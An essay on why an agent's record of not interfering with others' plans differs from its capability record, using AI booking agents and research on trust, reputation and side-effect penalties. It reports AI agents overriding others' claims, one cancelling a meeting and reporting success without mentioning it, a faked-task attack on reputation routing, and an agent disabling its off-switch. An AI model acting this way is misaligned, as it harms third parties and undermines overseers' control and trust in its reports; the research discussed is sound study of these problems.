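# Reputation for not interfering with other agents, and how it differs from reputation for capability

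## Trust in what an agent can do, and trust that it will not get in the way

An agent here is anything that pursues goals and acts on its own account, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Its reputation for capability is what others can find out about how often it succeeds at its own work, and its reputation for not interfering is what they can find out about whether it leaves their plans alone. Agents that share a calendar, a road or a power supply need both kinds of information about one another. An agent can have one reputation without deserving the other, which is easy to miss because the everyday word "reliable" covers both.

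Suppose several haulage companies use the same freight terminal, and each has an AI agent that books unloading slots for its lorries. An agent can place a hold on a slot while it looks for a driver. Under the terminal's rules, the hold belongs to that agent until it expires, but the software lets any agent release any hold so that a crashed program can't block a bay all day. Agent A is better at booking slots than any other agent at the terminal, and its lorries rarely wait. One morning A needs the ten o'clock slot and finds agent B's hold on it. A assumes the hold was abandoned, releases it and books the slot. A's own task succeeds, but B's driver is already on the road and has to wait in the yard until mid-afternoon.

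A interfered with B because it removed a condition that B's plan depended on and to which B had a recognised claim. Suppose that in one quarter A tried to book 500 slots and got 490. Its capability record, the evidence of how often an agent succeeds at what it sets out to do, is 98 per cent. In the same quarter, A came across another agent's live hold on a slot it wanted 40 times, and released the hold 9 times. Its non-interference record, the evidence of how often an agent avoided interfering when it had the opportunity, is 31 out of 40, or 77.5 per cent. Some of those 9 releases presumably helped A reach 490, so a company that picked A for its 98 per cent success rate would be choosing it partly for its habit of interfering with other agents.

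Trust also differs from reputation. Trust is one agent's estimate of how another will behave, which it uses to decide whether to rely on that agent. Computer scientists use the word in roughly this way. *Trust in ICT 2017* (2017), from ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, gives as a standard definition "a subjective expectation an entity has about another's future behaviour". Reputation is the shared record or opinion of an agent's past behaviour, available to agents that have never dealt with it. B's trust in A fell that morning, but A's reputation falls only if someone else learns of B's experience.

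Most philosophers think trust is more than an estimate of what someone will do. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that they usually start from the fact that people rely on chairs and the weather without trusting them, then disagree about what turns reliance into trust. Annette Baier says it is reliance on the other's goodwill. Katherine Hawley says it is a commitment. Someone who regularly eats a colleague's leftover lunch relies on the colleague but does not trust them, because the colleague never committed to bringing any. By Hawley's test B did not trust A either, since A had promised B nothing, and B may be disappointed but has no grounds to feel betrayed. Paul Faulkner allows a less demanding notion, "predictive trust", which is reliance plus the belief that the other party will come through. This notion suits the study of records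 better, because a record of past behaviour can support a prediction whatever the motives were, and it may be unclear whether an AI agent has any goodwill to appeal to.

### Relying on an agent, and being safe from it

In *Trust Theory*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2010) distinguish active trust from passive trust. Active trust goes with delegation. One agent counts on another for some action and expects a useful result, so it must believe that the other is competent and willing to act. Passive trust, which they also call negative or defensive trust, is "the expectation of receiving no harm" from the other agent. An agent with passive trust sees no need to stay alert, monitor the other's behaviour or take precautions. Castelfranchi and Falcone add that passive trust has a more primitive ingredient, a feeling that there is nothing to worry about.

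At the terminal, A's own company has active trust in A, with good reason. B delegates nothing to A and only needs A to keep off B's holds.

A company can compare booking agents before choosing one, but nobody chooses the other agents at the terminal, and B is exposed to all of them, including one that connected an hour ago. When active trust is justified, a lorry gets its slot, whereas the benefit of justified passive trust is that B can skip precautions. Without passive trust, B would have to check its hold every minute or hold two slots for each lorry, and if every agent did that, the calendar would soon be useless. Colquitt, Scott and LePine make a similar argument about workplaces in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Trust Propensity* (2007), where people who trust their colleagues can concentrate on the job instead of monitoring them.

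Theorists have given this form of trust much less attention. *Trust Theory* spends about two of its nearly four hundred pages on it. Castelfranchi and Falcone also reproduce a count by Sandro Castaldo, who analysed 72 definitions of trust published between the 1960s and the 1990s, mostly in management and marketing. Words for action appear 42 times and words for outcomes or performance 19 times. The list of frequent terms has no entry for harm, safety or interference, but it includes "risk" and "vulnerable", at 11 each, so these writers did consider the possibility of getting hurt. However, the count does not distinguish vulnerability to a delegate who fails to deliver from vulnerability to a neighbour who does damage.

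An earlier paper by the same two researchers shows what becomes of interference in a theory built around delegation. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, calculate how far one agent trusts another with a task as a product:

degree of trust = opportunity × ability × will do

The three factors are the strengths, between 0 and 1, of the beliefs that circumstances will let the other agent act successfully, that it is able to act, and that it will act. The last factor is itself a product, of the belief that the agent intends to act and the belief that it will persist. Multiplying assumes that the beliefs are independent. The paper counts interference by others among the external conditions of success, together with obstacles and adversities, so interference can enter the formula only through the first factor, opportunity. If B's owner is certain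 of B's intention and persistence, puts its ability at 0.98, and has noticed that one hold in five disappears, trust in B is 0.8 × 0.98 × 1, or about 0.78.

That is a sensible answer to the question of whether to leave the booking to B, but it treats A as part of the environment. The 0.8 lowers confidence in B's success without counting against A, which caused the losses. Castelfranchi and Falcone stress that the source of a risk matters because the remedies differ. External trouble calls for rules, guarantees and protective infrastructure, while doubts about a particular agent call for work on its motives or competence. The terminal's managers will lock down the software if they attribute lost holds to the terminal, but will want to know what A has done before if they attribute them to A. The paper mentions "unharmfulness", along with a sense of safety and the perception of goodwill, as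 a nucleus of trust, but no factor in the product represents it.

Diego Gambetta's much-quoted definition of trust merges the two forms. He says we trust someone when we think it probable enough that they will do something "beneficial or at least not detrimental to us" for us to consider cooperating with them. Castelfranchi and Falcone object that a single probability doesn't show which factors make it up, and that people reasonably decide differently in cases where the overall probability is the same.

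Active trust can formally cover non-interference if "leave B's hold alone" counts as an action that B delegates to A, but that is an odd way to describe the terminal. B would have to delegate the same non-action to every agent with access, for every hold, and A could hardly be willing to do it for B's sake without knowing that B existed. Passive trust often involves no decision at all. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) reports Niklas Luhmann's distinction between trust, where a person sees the risk and chooses to run it, and confidence, where no alternative comes to mind, as when someone leaves the house every morning without a weapon. B placed its hold with that kind of confidence, but next time it will have to decide whether to run the risk.

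### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Organisational psychologists classify trust by the qualities of the trusted party. Mayer and colleagues reviewed earlier lists of these qualities and kept three that recurred. Ability, which other writers call competence, is the set of skills that gives a party influence in a particular domain. Benevolence is how much the party seems to want to do good to the one who trusts it, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is its adherence to principles that the trusting party finds acceptable. Colquitt and colleagues call ability the "can-do" part of trustworthiness and the other two the "will-do" part, and they list promise fulfilment among the near-synonyms of integrity.

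This scheme also developed around delegation. Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable in the expectation that the other "will perform a particular action important to the trustor". B was not expecting A to perform any action. Still, the three qualities together seem as if they should cover non-interference.

A is undoubtedly good at booking, but that did not help B. It may have hurt B, since a slower agent would have reached the ten o'clock slot after B had confirmed it. A fell short in a different skill, telling a live hold from an abandoned one. Mayer and colleagues treat ability as specific to a domain; their example is an employee with technical skills whom nobody would ask to contact an important customer. A defender of the scheme can therefore count recognising live holds as a further ability, but must then admit that 490 successful bookings are no evidence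 of it. Even that ability would not be enough, because an agent can recognise a live hold and release it anyway.

B does not need A to be benevolent, and A's benevolence would not be enough to protect B. An agent that is indifferent to B but never touches a hold it did not place gives B all the non-interference it needs. A benevolent agent, however, can do damage if it notices a free slot at nine, concludes that B would prefer it, and moves B's booking forward when B's driver cannot arrive before ten. Mayer and colleagues describe much the same problem among people, where a well-meaning mentor who does not know what to tell whom in the organisation can seriously harm a protégé's career. Castelfranchi and Falcone tie safety rather closely to goodwill. In a passage from their 2001 chapter *Social Trust*, included in the definitions collected by the digital records research project InterPARES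 Trust, they write that belief in another's benevolence supports "the belief and feeling of unharmfulness". This seems right as an account of why people feel safe, but using it to judge which agents are safe would misjudge both the indifferent agent and the meddling one.

That leaves integrity, which comes closest to non-interference. An agent that accepts the rule about holds and sticks to it will seldom interfere with others. But A can accept the rule and still release B's hold by mistake. In the original story, A believed the hold was no longer live, so it broke no principle it held, and it had made B no promise. If A's clock ran an hour fast, A would release live holds day after day with its integrity intact. Integrity can also give an agent a reason to interfere. If an agent that scrupulously keeps its promises has promised its owner the earliest possible slot, that promise alone gives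 it a reason to release B's hold.

So a driver may be stranded because an agent's clock was fast, its help was misplaced, nobody told it about a rule, or it disregarded B. Ability, benevolence and integrity may explain what an agent does, whereas a non-interference record counts how often it interferes. The scheme therefore helps anyone who has to act on such a record, since an engineer can correct a clock in an afternoon but disregard is harder to correct. But high marks on the three qualities are not enough to infer a good record. An agent could earn them for doing its own job well, treating its own client kindly and keeping its own promises, without anyone checking how it treats third parties.

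### Agents with different owners

A company that runs every agent at the terminal can program them all to respect holds, but it can't do so once the agents belong to different owners. Ghoroghi (2026), in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment*, describes this change in buildings and cities, where AI agents for heating, energy and transport are arriving "vendor by vendor, one building at a time". Ghoroghi observes that research on energy management has mostly modelled controllers that cooperate towards a shared objective or trade in a market with fixed rules. In the newer open systems, agents come and go, and nobody can assume that they share an objective. A tenant's agent will have to deal with agents from makers it has never encountered, running models whose origins it cannot inspect. Because it has no past dealings with them to rely on, Ghoroghi follows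 earlier work on computational trust in regarding reputation as the institutional memory of large anonymous societies. The paper is a research agenda and does not measure how often such agents conflict in practice.

It does describe a conflict between agents that closely resembles the booking case. A heating command that breaks no rule still uses some of a building's stored warmth or spare electrical capacity, which leaves less for the next agent that asks. Ghoroghi warns that agents have a reason to race for the shared capacity if the system approves requests one at a time. A capable agent will tend to win such races. Whether this interferes with the other agents is less clear than it was with B's hold, because nobody had reserved the warmth.

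Ghoroghi also notes that research on the built environment currently treats untrusted components as a cyber-security problem, where the check is whether an attacker has compromised an agent. In computational trust, on Ghoroghi's account, the check is whether an uncompromised agent is "competent and worth relying upon". Agent A would pass both checks, because nobody has tampered with it and its own company is right to rely on it.

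## Deciding whether to keep two records instead of one

Keeping a second record takes extra work because somebody has to define interference, notice when it happens and find out who caused it, whereas most companies already know whether their own tasks succeeded. The work is worthwhile only if a single record would lead people to choose the wrong agent often enough, or with serious enough consequences.

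### When a single score picks the wrong agent

Suppose a haulage company has to choose between two new booking agents. They can go by A and B again, though they are not the pair from the freight terminal. A succeeds in 95 per cent of its tasks and interferes with another agent once in every 200. B succeeds in 85 per cent and interferes once in every 10,000. A success is worth 10 and an interference costs 2,000, so the average value of a task is:

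A: 0.95 × 10 − 2,000/200 = 9.5 − 10 = −0.5

B: 0.85 × 10 − 2,000/10,000 = 8.5 − 0.2 = 8.3

The company would do better with no agent than with A. But suppose it consults a platform that publishes the share of tasks each agent "completed without incident". If interference is equally likely on successful and failed tasks, A scores about 94.5 per cent and B about 85 per cent, so A ranks first. This score treats an interference like a failed task, so a loss of 2,000 weighs the same as a missed gain of 10.

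Averaging two separate measures does not help. *The impact of competence and benevolence in a computational model of Trust* (Deljoo, van Engers and colleagues, 2018) estimates an agent's competence and benevolence separately and then averages them into one score. If the platform averaged each agent's success rate with its rate of interference-free tasks, A would get 0.97 and B 0.92.

A single number, such as the average value per task, can rank the two agents correctly, but only for a company with those particular stakes. If an interference costs 100 instead of 2,000, A is worth 9.0 per task and B 8.49, so A is the better choice. The two are equal when an interference costs about 204, roughly the value of twenty successes. It may cost less than that at a yard where a lost slot means a short wait, and far more at one that handles refrigerated vaccines. A published score with fixed weights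 will rank the agents wrongly for one of these yards, whereas two records let each yard apply its own weights.

The calculation also assumes that whoever chooses the agent counts all the harm from interference, but most of that harm usually falls on other companies. If none of it falls on A's owner, A is worth 9.5 to the owner and B only 8.5, so the owner will pick A even after reading both records. The non-interference record is therefore most useful to whoever admits agents to a shared system and to those who work alongside them.

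*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores 15 AI models on overall reliability by averaging their consistency, predictability and robustness, but leaves safety out of the average. Its safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability that an agent breaks a rule and the average severity of the violations, which runs from 0.25 to 1. Even if every interference counted as maximally severe, A would score 0.995 and B 0.9999. A interferes fifty times as often as B, but the gap of half a percentage point would barely show in an average. The paper gives a similar reason for leaving safety out, that averaging obscures rare but catastrophic failures, and treats any decline in safety as a hard constraint instead. The haulage company could do the same by refusing any agent that interferes more than once in 1,000 tasks and choosing the most capable of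 the rest. It would then not need to decide exactly how heavily to weigh interference against capability.

### Competence and integrity in a repeated game

The nearest thing to an experiment on separate records is *A Framework for Decomposing Reputation in MAS into Competence and Integrity* (Smith and desJardins, 2005), which simulated multi-agent systems (MAS) in which some agents have separate estimates of competence and integrity. Competence, c, is the probability that an agent successfully carries out the action it intended. Integrity is its commitment to doing what it said it would do. The paper represents integrity by a discount factor, γ, which is the agent's belief about how likely the game is to continue for another round. An agent that expects a long game has a reputation to protect, so it has more reason to resist a chance to cheat than one that expects the game to end soon.

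The game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and its partner gets 0. In this version, a random number M multiplies the payoffs in each round. M follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so most rounds have small stakes and a few have very large ones. An agent can therefore play a confidence trick, cooperating when the stakes are small and defecting when they are large.

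A simplified calculation shows roughly when the trick is worthwhile. Suppose that a partner who has suffered one defection never cooperates again. An agent that defects gains 2M now, because it gets 5M instead of 3M, and loses an average of 2 in every later round, because it gets 1 instead of 3. The expected number of later rounds is γ/(1 − γ), so defecting is worthwhile when M is greater than γ/(1 − γ). When γ is 0.9, M must exceed 9, which happens about once in 8,000 rounds. When γ is 0.8, M must exceed 4, which happens about once in 55 rounds.

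Smith and desJardins started with 50 agents for each of six strategies. Three strategies use no estimates: always cooperate, always defect, and tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. The other three use both players' competence, along with both players' γ, only the agent's own, or only its partner's. An agent that considers both γ values uses the lower one, because a partner that expects a short game will probably defect anyway. In each generation, all the agents played one another in a tournament, and those with higher average payoffs reproduced more. They ran this for 1,000 generations with each of 25 combinations of γ and c, and always gave the agents correct estimates.

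With γ at 0.9 and c at 1.0, the agents that always defected died out and no other strategy had an advantage. This fits the calculation above, because opportunities for a profitable trick were rare. With γ at 0.8 and c at 1.0, the two strategies that considered their own γ quickly eliminated the others, including tit-for-tat. But when c also fell to 0.8, tit-for-tat won easily, and those two strategies survived only in small numbers.

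Accidental defections explain the reversal. If two agents both intend to cooperate and each succeeds 80 per cent of the time, both succeed in only 64 per cent of rounds. In more than a third of rounds, at least one of them defects without meaning to. The estimating agents assume that a player who suffers a defection turns "grim" and defects for the rest of the game, so after a single accident they see nothing to gain from cooperating. Tit-for-tat returns to cooperation as soon as its partner does. Smith and desJardins blame the grim assumption for the defeat, and nothing in their results suggests that separating c from γ was itself the mistake. Still, these agents knew both qualities perfectly and lost to a rule that uses neither, because they were wrong about how players behave after a defection.

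The experiment is weaker evidence for keeping two records than it may appear. None of the strategies used a single merged reputation, so Smith and desJardins never compared two records with one. The strategy based only on an agent's own γ also thrived at γ = 0.8, while the one based only on its partner's γ died out, so there is little evidence here that tracking other agents' integrity helps. The winners may also have prospered partly by knowing when to cheat, which would not make them good neighbours.

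In the game, a merged score would miss the difference between accidental defection and deliberate cheating. Suppose one agent never intends to cheat but has a competence of 0.95, so it defects by accident in 5 per cent of rounds. A second agent has perfect competence and a γ of 0.75. By the simplified calculation, it cheats whenever M exceeds 3, which also happens in about 5 per cent of rounds. Both agents cooperate about 95 per cent of the time, but the average stake is 4 when the second defects and 1 when the first does, so the second does about four times as much damage. A partner could tell them apart by checking whether the defections cluster in high-stakes rounds.

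In later work, the agents had to find out such things for themselves. In *Learning to trust in the competence and commitment of agents*, Smith and desJardins (2009) gave the learning agent a set of competing hypotheses about its partner, which it evaluated as the two agents played. They used the Harsanyi transformation, which turns uncertainty about an opponent into a game against several possible types of opponent, each with its own probability. The learning agents did well against fixed strategies, classic strategies such as tit-for-tat, and other learners. So an agent can use its own experience to judge both competence and commitment, at least in a simulation where the same two agents meet repeatedly.

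Integrity, as Smith and desJardins use the term, only partly matches non-interference and is closer to promise-keeping. Players in a prisoner's dilemma know that they are dealing with each other, but an agent at the terminal can strand a driver it has never heard of, whose company it promised nothing. Smith and desJardins also classify failures by cause, so an agent with a fast clock and one that releases live holds on purpose would get opposite profiles, though both have bad non-interference records.

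### Skill and scarce data

Avoiding interference takes skill. An agent has to notice what others are relying on, foresee how its actions will affect them, and find another way to finish its task. If agents that are good at their own work are also good at this, a separate record of interference would mostly duplicate the capability record.

There is some evidence for this among AI models. Rabanser and colleagues tested whether models followed the rules in a simulated customer-service job, where they could issue refunds and change bookings. The most capable model from each provider followed the rules best. But the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is partly an arithmetic error that more capable models should make less often, whatever their attitude to rules. The test covered only 26 tasks, and another AI model judged the violations. The rules also protected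 the company and its customers, while a non-interference record is about harm to other agents' plans. I expect some correlation between capability and non-interference to survive better tests, but it would not show which models are exceptions, as A is.

Researchers who borrow methods from psychological testing have measured more directly whether tendencies add anything to abilities. They distinguish capabilities from propensities, which *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines as what a system can do and what it tends to do. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, point out that more ability should never make success less likely, whereas a tendency can be too strong as well as too weak. They therefore model the chance of success as a hump:

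P(success) = K × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the system's tendency, and l and u are the lower and upper limits of what the task tolerates. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, a sets how steeply it rises, and K scales the curve's peak to 1. Without the upper limit, the formula reduces to a standard model of ability.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues studied four tendencies: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, introversion, and making claims about things one does not know. They trained a classifier to predict which questions an AI model would answer correctly, with and without information about these tendencies. On six ordinary benchmarks, they left out the colour preference and measured how much the other three tendencies improved AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random success above a random failure. Across 12 models, the average gain was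 0.019 on questions from a benchmark the classifier had not seen. When it had trained on questions from the same benchmarks, the gain was 0.0015, too small to distinguish from chance.

These gains are small, but they come from predicting correct answers, where ability ought to matter most. None of the four tendencies is a tendency to interfere. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more in long tasks and social settings, which they leave for future work. The hump does fit the booking case. An agent that releases holds too readily strands other companies' drivers, which lowers its non-interference record, and one that won't touch even an expired hold misses slots it could have had, which lowers its capability record.

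Splitting a record also leaves less data in each part. Xia and Wang (2026) study this problem in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, but for competence at different skills, so their results apply to non-interference only by analogy. They compare giving each agent a single score with giving it a separate score for each skill. They also test an intermediate method, in which the score for one skill includes evidence from related skills at a reduced weight. In simulations with 12 agents and four skills, they measured how far the chosen agent fell short of the best one available. When the agents were highly specialised and had one observation per skill, the average shortfall was 0.176 with fully separate scores and 0.107 with shared evidence. A single score was good enough when agents were similar, and fully separate scores did well when data were plentiful.

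Xia and Wang also looked at published results for 14 agents on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps. Giving every task to the best agent overall would have produced an average score of 0.743, compared with 0.784 for giving each task to the best agent for its app. On a harder set of tasks, the gain was only 0.010, below the 0.03 they had set as the minimum worthwhile gain. They attribute the modest benefit partly to the agents' similarity, so it could be larger in a more varied market. At present, though, separate scores for each app improve little on a single competence score.

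Some designs score each skill separately but still mix conduct into the scores. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a separate reputation card for each type of work, though it reports no experiments. In its example, a client who needs a security audit can choose between an agent with 500 debugging tasks at 92 per cent success and one with only 50 debugging tasks but 30 expert-checked security audits at 85 per cent. A single score would probably favour the debugger, while separate cards favour the auditor. However, an integrity violation lowers the score on the same card, so a client who looks only at that score cannot tell a poor auditor from a good one that misbehaved.

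Interference data will often be scarcer than data on skills. Over 100 tasks, agent A has about a 61 per cent chance of interfering with nobody, so a platform could easily see the same clean sheet for A and B. It might be tempted to fill the gap with evidence from the capability record. Xia and Wang show how badly that can go. In one of their attacks, an agent has a perfect score on a note-taking app and no experience of phone tasks. If it has completed n note-taking tasks with an average score of s, its estimated score for phone tasks is:

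(β × n × s)/(β × n) = s

Both β and n cancel, so a single faked note-taking task is enough for a perfect phone score, and lowering β or capping the number of note-taking tasks doesn't help. The router then gives the attacker every phone task, and the shortfall rises from 0 to 0.94. A rule against borrowing for any agent with no direct evidence on the skill does help. To get around it, the attacker has to attempt a phone task, fail, and outweigh the failure with 64 note-taking tasks.

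For the same reason, an agent with hundreds of successful bookings but no exposures (occasions on which it could have interfered) should have an empty non-interference record, not a high one. The rule would probably protect a non-interference record less well than a skill record, because an agent that means to interfere later can behave well during a few easy exposures, while an agent with no phone skills cannot avoid failing at phone tasks.

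### When people supply the ratings

Many reputation systems depend on people's opinions, and people do not judge conduct and ability separately. *Unethical and Inept?* (Stellar and Willer, 2018) reports experiments with 1,567 participants. In a pilot with 98 people, 82 per cent considered private misconduct irrelevant to job competence in every case they saw. But when other participants rated particular people, such misconduct lowered their ratings. In one experiment, 490 students rated how good various men were at their jobs, from 0 to 10. Men who had done something immoral outside work, such as stealing from a shop or neglecting an elderly parent, averaged 4.57, while men who had failed to learn a skill unrelated to their work, such as swimming, averaged 6.29.

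Another experiment used something closer to a non-interference record. Participants read about someone who had supposedly taken part in an earlier study, and rated his competence as a student and employee out of 7. His average rating was 4.13 when they were told he had cheated, 5.14 when they were told nothing about his conduct, and 5.18 when they were told he had passed up an opportunity to cheat. Cheating therefore lowered his rating by about a point, but resisting the temptation did not measurably raise it.

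Stellar and Willer think that people take immoral behaviour as a sign of low social intelligence, and regard social intelligence as part of competence. In their last experiment, immorality no longer significantly lowered ratings of a man's competence when participants learned that his colleagues considered him highly socially intelligent. But the change in this effect was not itself significant, so the result only modestly supports their explanation. They did not test whether immoral people really are less competent.

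*If Immoral Then Unable* (2026) reports four experiments with 1,418 participants, who inferred low ability from bad moral behaviour more strongly than they inferred immorality from poor ability. Good behaviour produced no such asymmetry. The effect was stronger for extreme misdeeds than for moderate ones, and the paper attributes part of it to people finding immoral behaviour more threatening than incompetence.

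These experiments did not test whether people judge software in the same way, but if people do, a dispatcher who loses a slot to A may mark down A's booking skill as well as its conduct. A second box on the rating form would not fix that, since the same annoyed dispatcher fills in both. One bad act may be evidence of future conduct, but it should not change the count of slots A booked. A platform can keep skill and conduct separate by recording events, such as whether the agent got its slot and whether it released a live hold, before asking anyone for an opinion.

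### When separation pays

The choice between A and B can be put more generally. Let v be the value of a success and L the cost of an interference, and suppose one agent succeeds more often but also interferes more often. The cleaner agent is the better choice when:

L/v > (difference in success rates)/(difference in interference rates)

For A and B the right-hand side is 0.10/0.0049, or about 20. If the more capable agent also interferes less, one record is enough to choose it. Separate records are useful when the two rankings disagree and interference does a lot of harm relative to the value of a success. They are even more useful when the people who consult them have different stakes, because no single set of weights will suit everyone.

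Someone must also be able to collect the evidence with reasonable effort. If the terminal's software already logs who released which hold and when the hold was due to expire, a second record takes little extra work and is worth starting even while most of its entries are still empty. The heating agents that Ghoroghi describes are a harder case. Meters could establish which agent used up a building's stored warmth, but the managers would first have to decide whether that counts as interference.

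## Stating what counts as interference

Before the terminal's managers can count A's interferences, they have to decide what to compare B's position with after A acts. They could compare it with B's position just before, with what it would have been if A had done nothing, or with what B was entitled to. A's release of B's hold on the ten o'clock slot was interference by all three comparisons, because B had the slot, would have kept it, and had a right to it under the terminal's rules. The comparisons give different results in less blatant cases.

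Suppose the terminal auctions a slot that nobody holds, and A outbids B. B would have won if A had stayed out, so B is worse off because A bid. But B had no slot before the auction and was entitled only to have its bid considered. Or suppose B's hold expires at half past nine while A is waiting for the slot. B is worse off than it was a minute earlier, though A did nothing to cause this. Now suppose A releases B's hold at twenty past nine, while it is still valid, and ten minutes later a burst pipe closes the bay for the day. B would have lost the slot anyway, but A still took something that belonged to B.

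| Event | Is B worse off than before? | Is B worse off than if A had done nothing? | Did A take what B was entitled to? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A releases B's live hold | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A outbids B for a free slot | No | Yes | No |
| B's hold expires while A waits | Yes | No | No |
| A releases B's hold just before the bay closes | Yes | No | Yes |

Judging interference by what each agent is entitled to gives the most sensible results. Outbidding B can spoil its plan as thoroughly as deleting its reservation, but B was not entitled to win the auction, and other agents were free to bid. If outbidding counted as interference, an agent at a busy terminal could keep a clean record only by never booking anything. Kalia, Zhang and Singh make a similar point about trust in *Trustworthy Decision Making via Commitments*. They argue that when a merchant ignores a customer's request for a quote,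 the customer should trust the merchant less only if the merchant had committed to giving quotes.

The drawback is that the test's verdicts can be no better than the rules it applies. If the terminal's rules let any agent take over any hold, A's record would show no interference even though B's driver would still be stuck in the yard. Where there are no rules yet, as with the stored warmth in Ghoroghi's buildings, the test can't determine whether an agent interfered.

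The measured rate of unauthorised changes depends on the list of entitlements, as a benchmark of office work illustrates. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) sets 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, lists the changes that the user authorised in each, and counts almost any other change as "collateral damage". Across 11 AI models, 15.2 per cent of runs included an unauthorised change. The rate falls to 7.6 per cent if only changes visible outside the workspace count, such as an email to a customer. Three people checked a sample of the changes and reached a clear majority on 78, of which 72 matched the benchmark's judgement, but they could not settle some of the others. Because the permissions came from the agent's own user, the benchmark measures overreach, which only partly coincides with interference. Still, it supports keeping a record separate from the one for capability,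 since GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 achieved the user's goal almost equally often (88.1 and 87.6 per cent) but made unauthorised changes in 7.5 and 23.9 per cent of runs.

When nobody has written down who is entitled to what, a record-keeper can presume that whoever is already using something has a claim to it. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) do roughly this in *ClashBench*, in 268 cases where an AI agent's new task needs something that an existing task is using. They first confirmed that each conflict was real by checking that the new task succeeded when the resource was free, ran into trouble while the existing task was using it, and succeeded again once the existing task released it. In one run, the agent had to book a room for eight and invite some clients. A team's recurring meeting occupied the only suitable room, so the agent cancelled the meeting, took the room and reported success without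 mentioning the team.

Across 17 models, 44.5 per cent of runs ended with the new task done and the existing one broken. An AI judge found deliberate interference, including failed attempts, in 57.1 per cent. A record-keeper also has to choose between these counts, because an agent's failed attempt to seize a room is evidence about the agent even though it did the team no harm.

### Whose plans count

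A's bookings affect drivers, customers waiting for goods, and people who live next to the yard, as well as the other booking agents. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) even proposes that an AI system take account of its effects on waterways and the climate. That may be a good aim for an agent's behavior, but nobody could keep a fair count of interferences defined so broadly. A more workable policy is to count interference with a plan only if the plan's owner had registered a claim where A could have seen it before acting. B's hold qualifies because the calendar shows who placed it and when it expires, but B's private hope of finishing early doesn't.

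Under this policy, A never gets a bad mark for failing to guess, but the drivers depend on their companies to register claims for them.

Agents may recognise a claim and still not respect it. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, the agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7 per cent of runs, and they deliberately interfered in 68.5 per cent of those. In the runs where they did not, they interfered 36.1 per cent of the time. This difference probably doesn't mean that recognition causes interference, because an agent usually has to find out what is in its way before it can remove it.

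If nobody has published the claims, the agent has to estimate what others want. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) describes one approach, which is to project the agent's own rewards onto the other agent. A would then consider how much it would mind losing the hold if it were in B's place. This works only to the extent that the two want similar things. An agent that books slots for gravel would badly underestimate how much losing a slot harms a company carrying vaccines.

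### Penalties for side effects

AI safety researchers have looked for ways to avoid listing every possible disruption. They work mainly with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, and they subtract a penalty for side effects from that reward. Like the terminal's managers, they have to choose what to compare the results with.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, base the penalty on what the agent can still bring about:

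penalty = (1/N) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state of the world and s′ is the state it is compared with. R(s; x) is how easily the agent can get from s to another state x, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the sum runs over all N possible states. The penalty is the average loss of reachability, with no credit for gains. If the calendar has 100 possible states and A's action puts 20 of them permanently out of reach, the penalty is 0.2. The agent receives its ordinary reward minus β times the penalty, where β sets the importance of side effects.

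The choice of s′ strongly affected the agent's behaviour. In a simulated restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, and the agent can reach its goal without touching the dish. When s′ was the starting state, the penalty against side effects led the agent to interfere by taking the sushi off the belt, because a customer who eats it changes the world irreversibly. Setting s′ to the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted solved that problem but created another. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, as it would have done without the rescue.

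The remedy, proposed in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), is to compare each action with doing nothing at that one step. This comparison alone misses delayed effects, since a vase that the agent has just placed on the belt has not yet broken. Krakovna and colleagues therefore let both versions of the world run on, with the agent idle, before comparing them. With these changes, the agent neither took the sushi nor put the vase back.

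Another weakness is that an agent driving on a winding road would crash if it did nothing, so it isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car. This is the burst-pipe problem again. The exact calculation is also feasible only in tiny simulated worlds. For B, the main problem is that R describes what A can reach. If A could always restore B's hold, it would receive little or no penalty for releasing it, even if it never restored it.

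Attainable utility preservation, the method of Turner and colleagues, replaces reachable states with goals:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a)/scale(s)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and then pursued an extra goal i as well as possible. The symbol ∅ means doing nothing, R(s, a) is now the ordinary reward for the task, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Dividing by scale(s), the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), keeps the penalty from depending on the units of reward. The extra goals can be random, and five were enough in the experiments. The idea is that spilled paint makes many goals harder to achieve, so an agent that protects its ability to pursue a few arbitrary ones will usually avoid spilling it.

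The penalty also counts gains in ability. Otherwise an agent could avoid being switched off without penalty, since staying on only increases what it can achieve. The full method passed all five of its tests, including one where the agent had to leave a moving pallet alone. A simpler version, which compared acting with waiting only one step ahead, disabled its off-switch. An agent that waits one step can still disable the switch at the next, so disabling it now looks almost harmless. In the paper's worked example, the penalty is 1 when it should be 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the one before. With γ at 0.996, as in the experiments, it should be 250.

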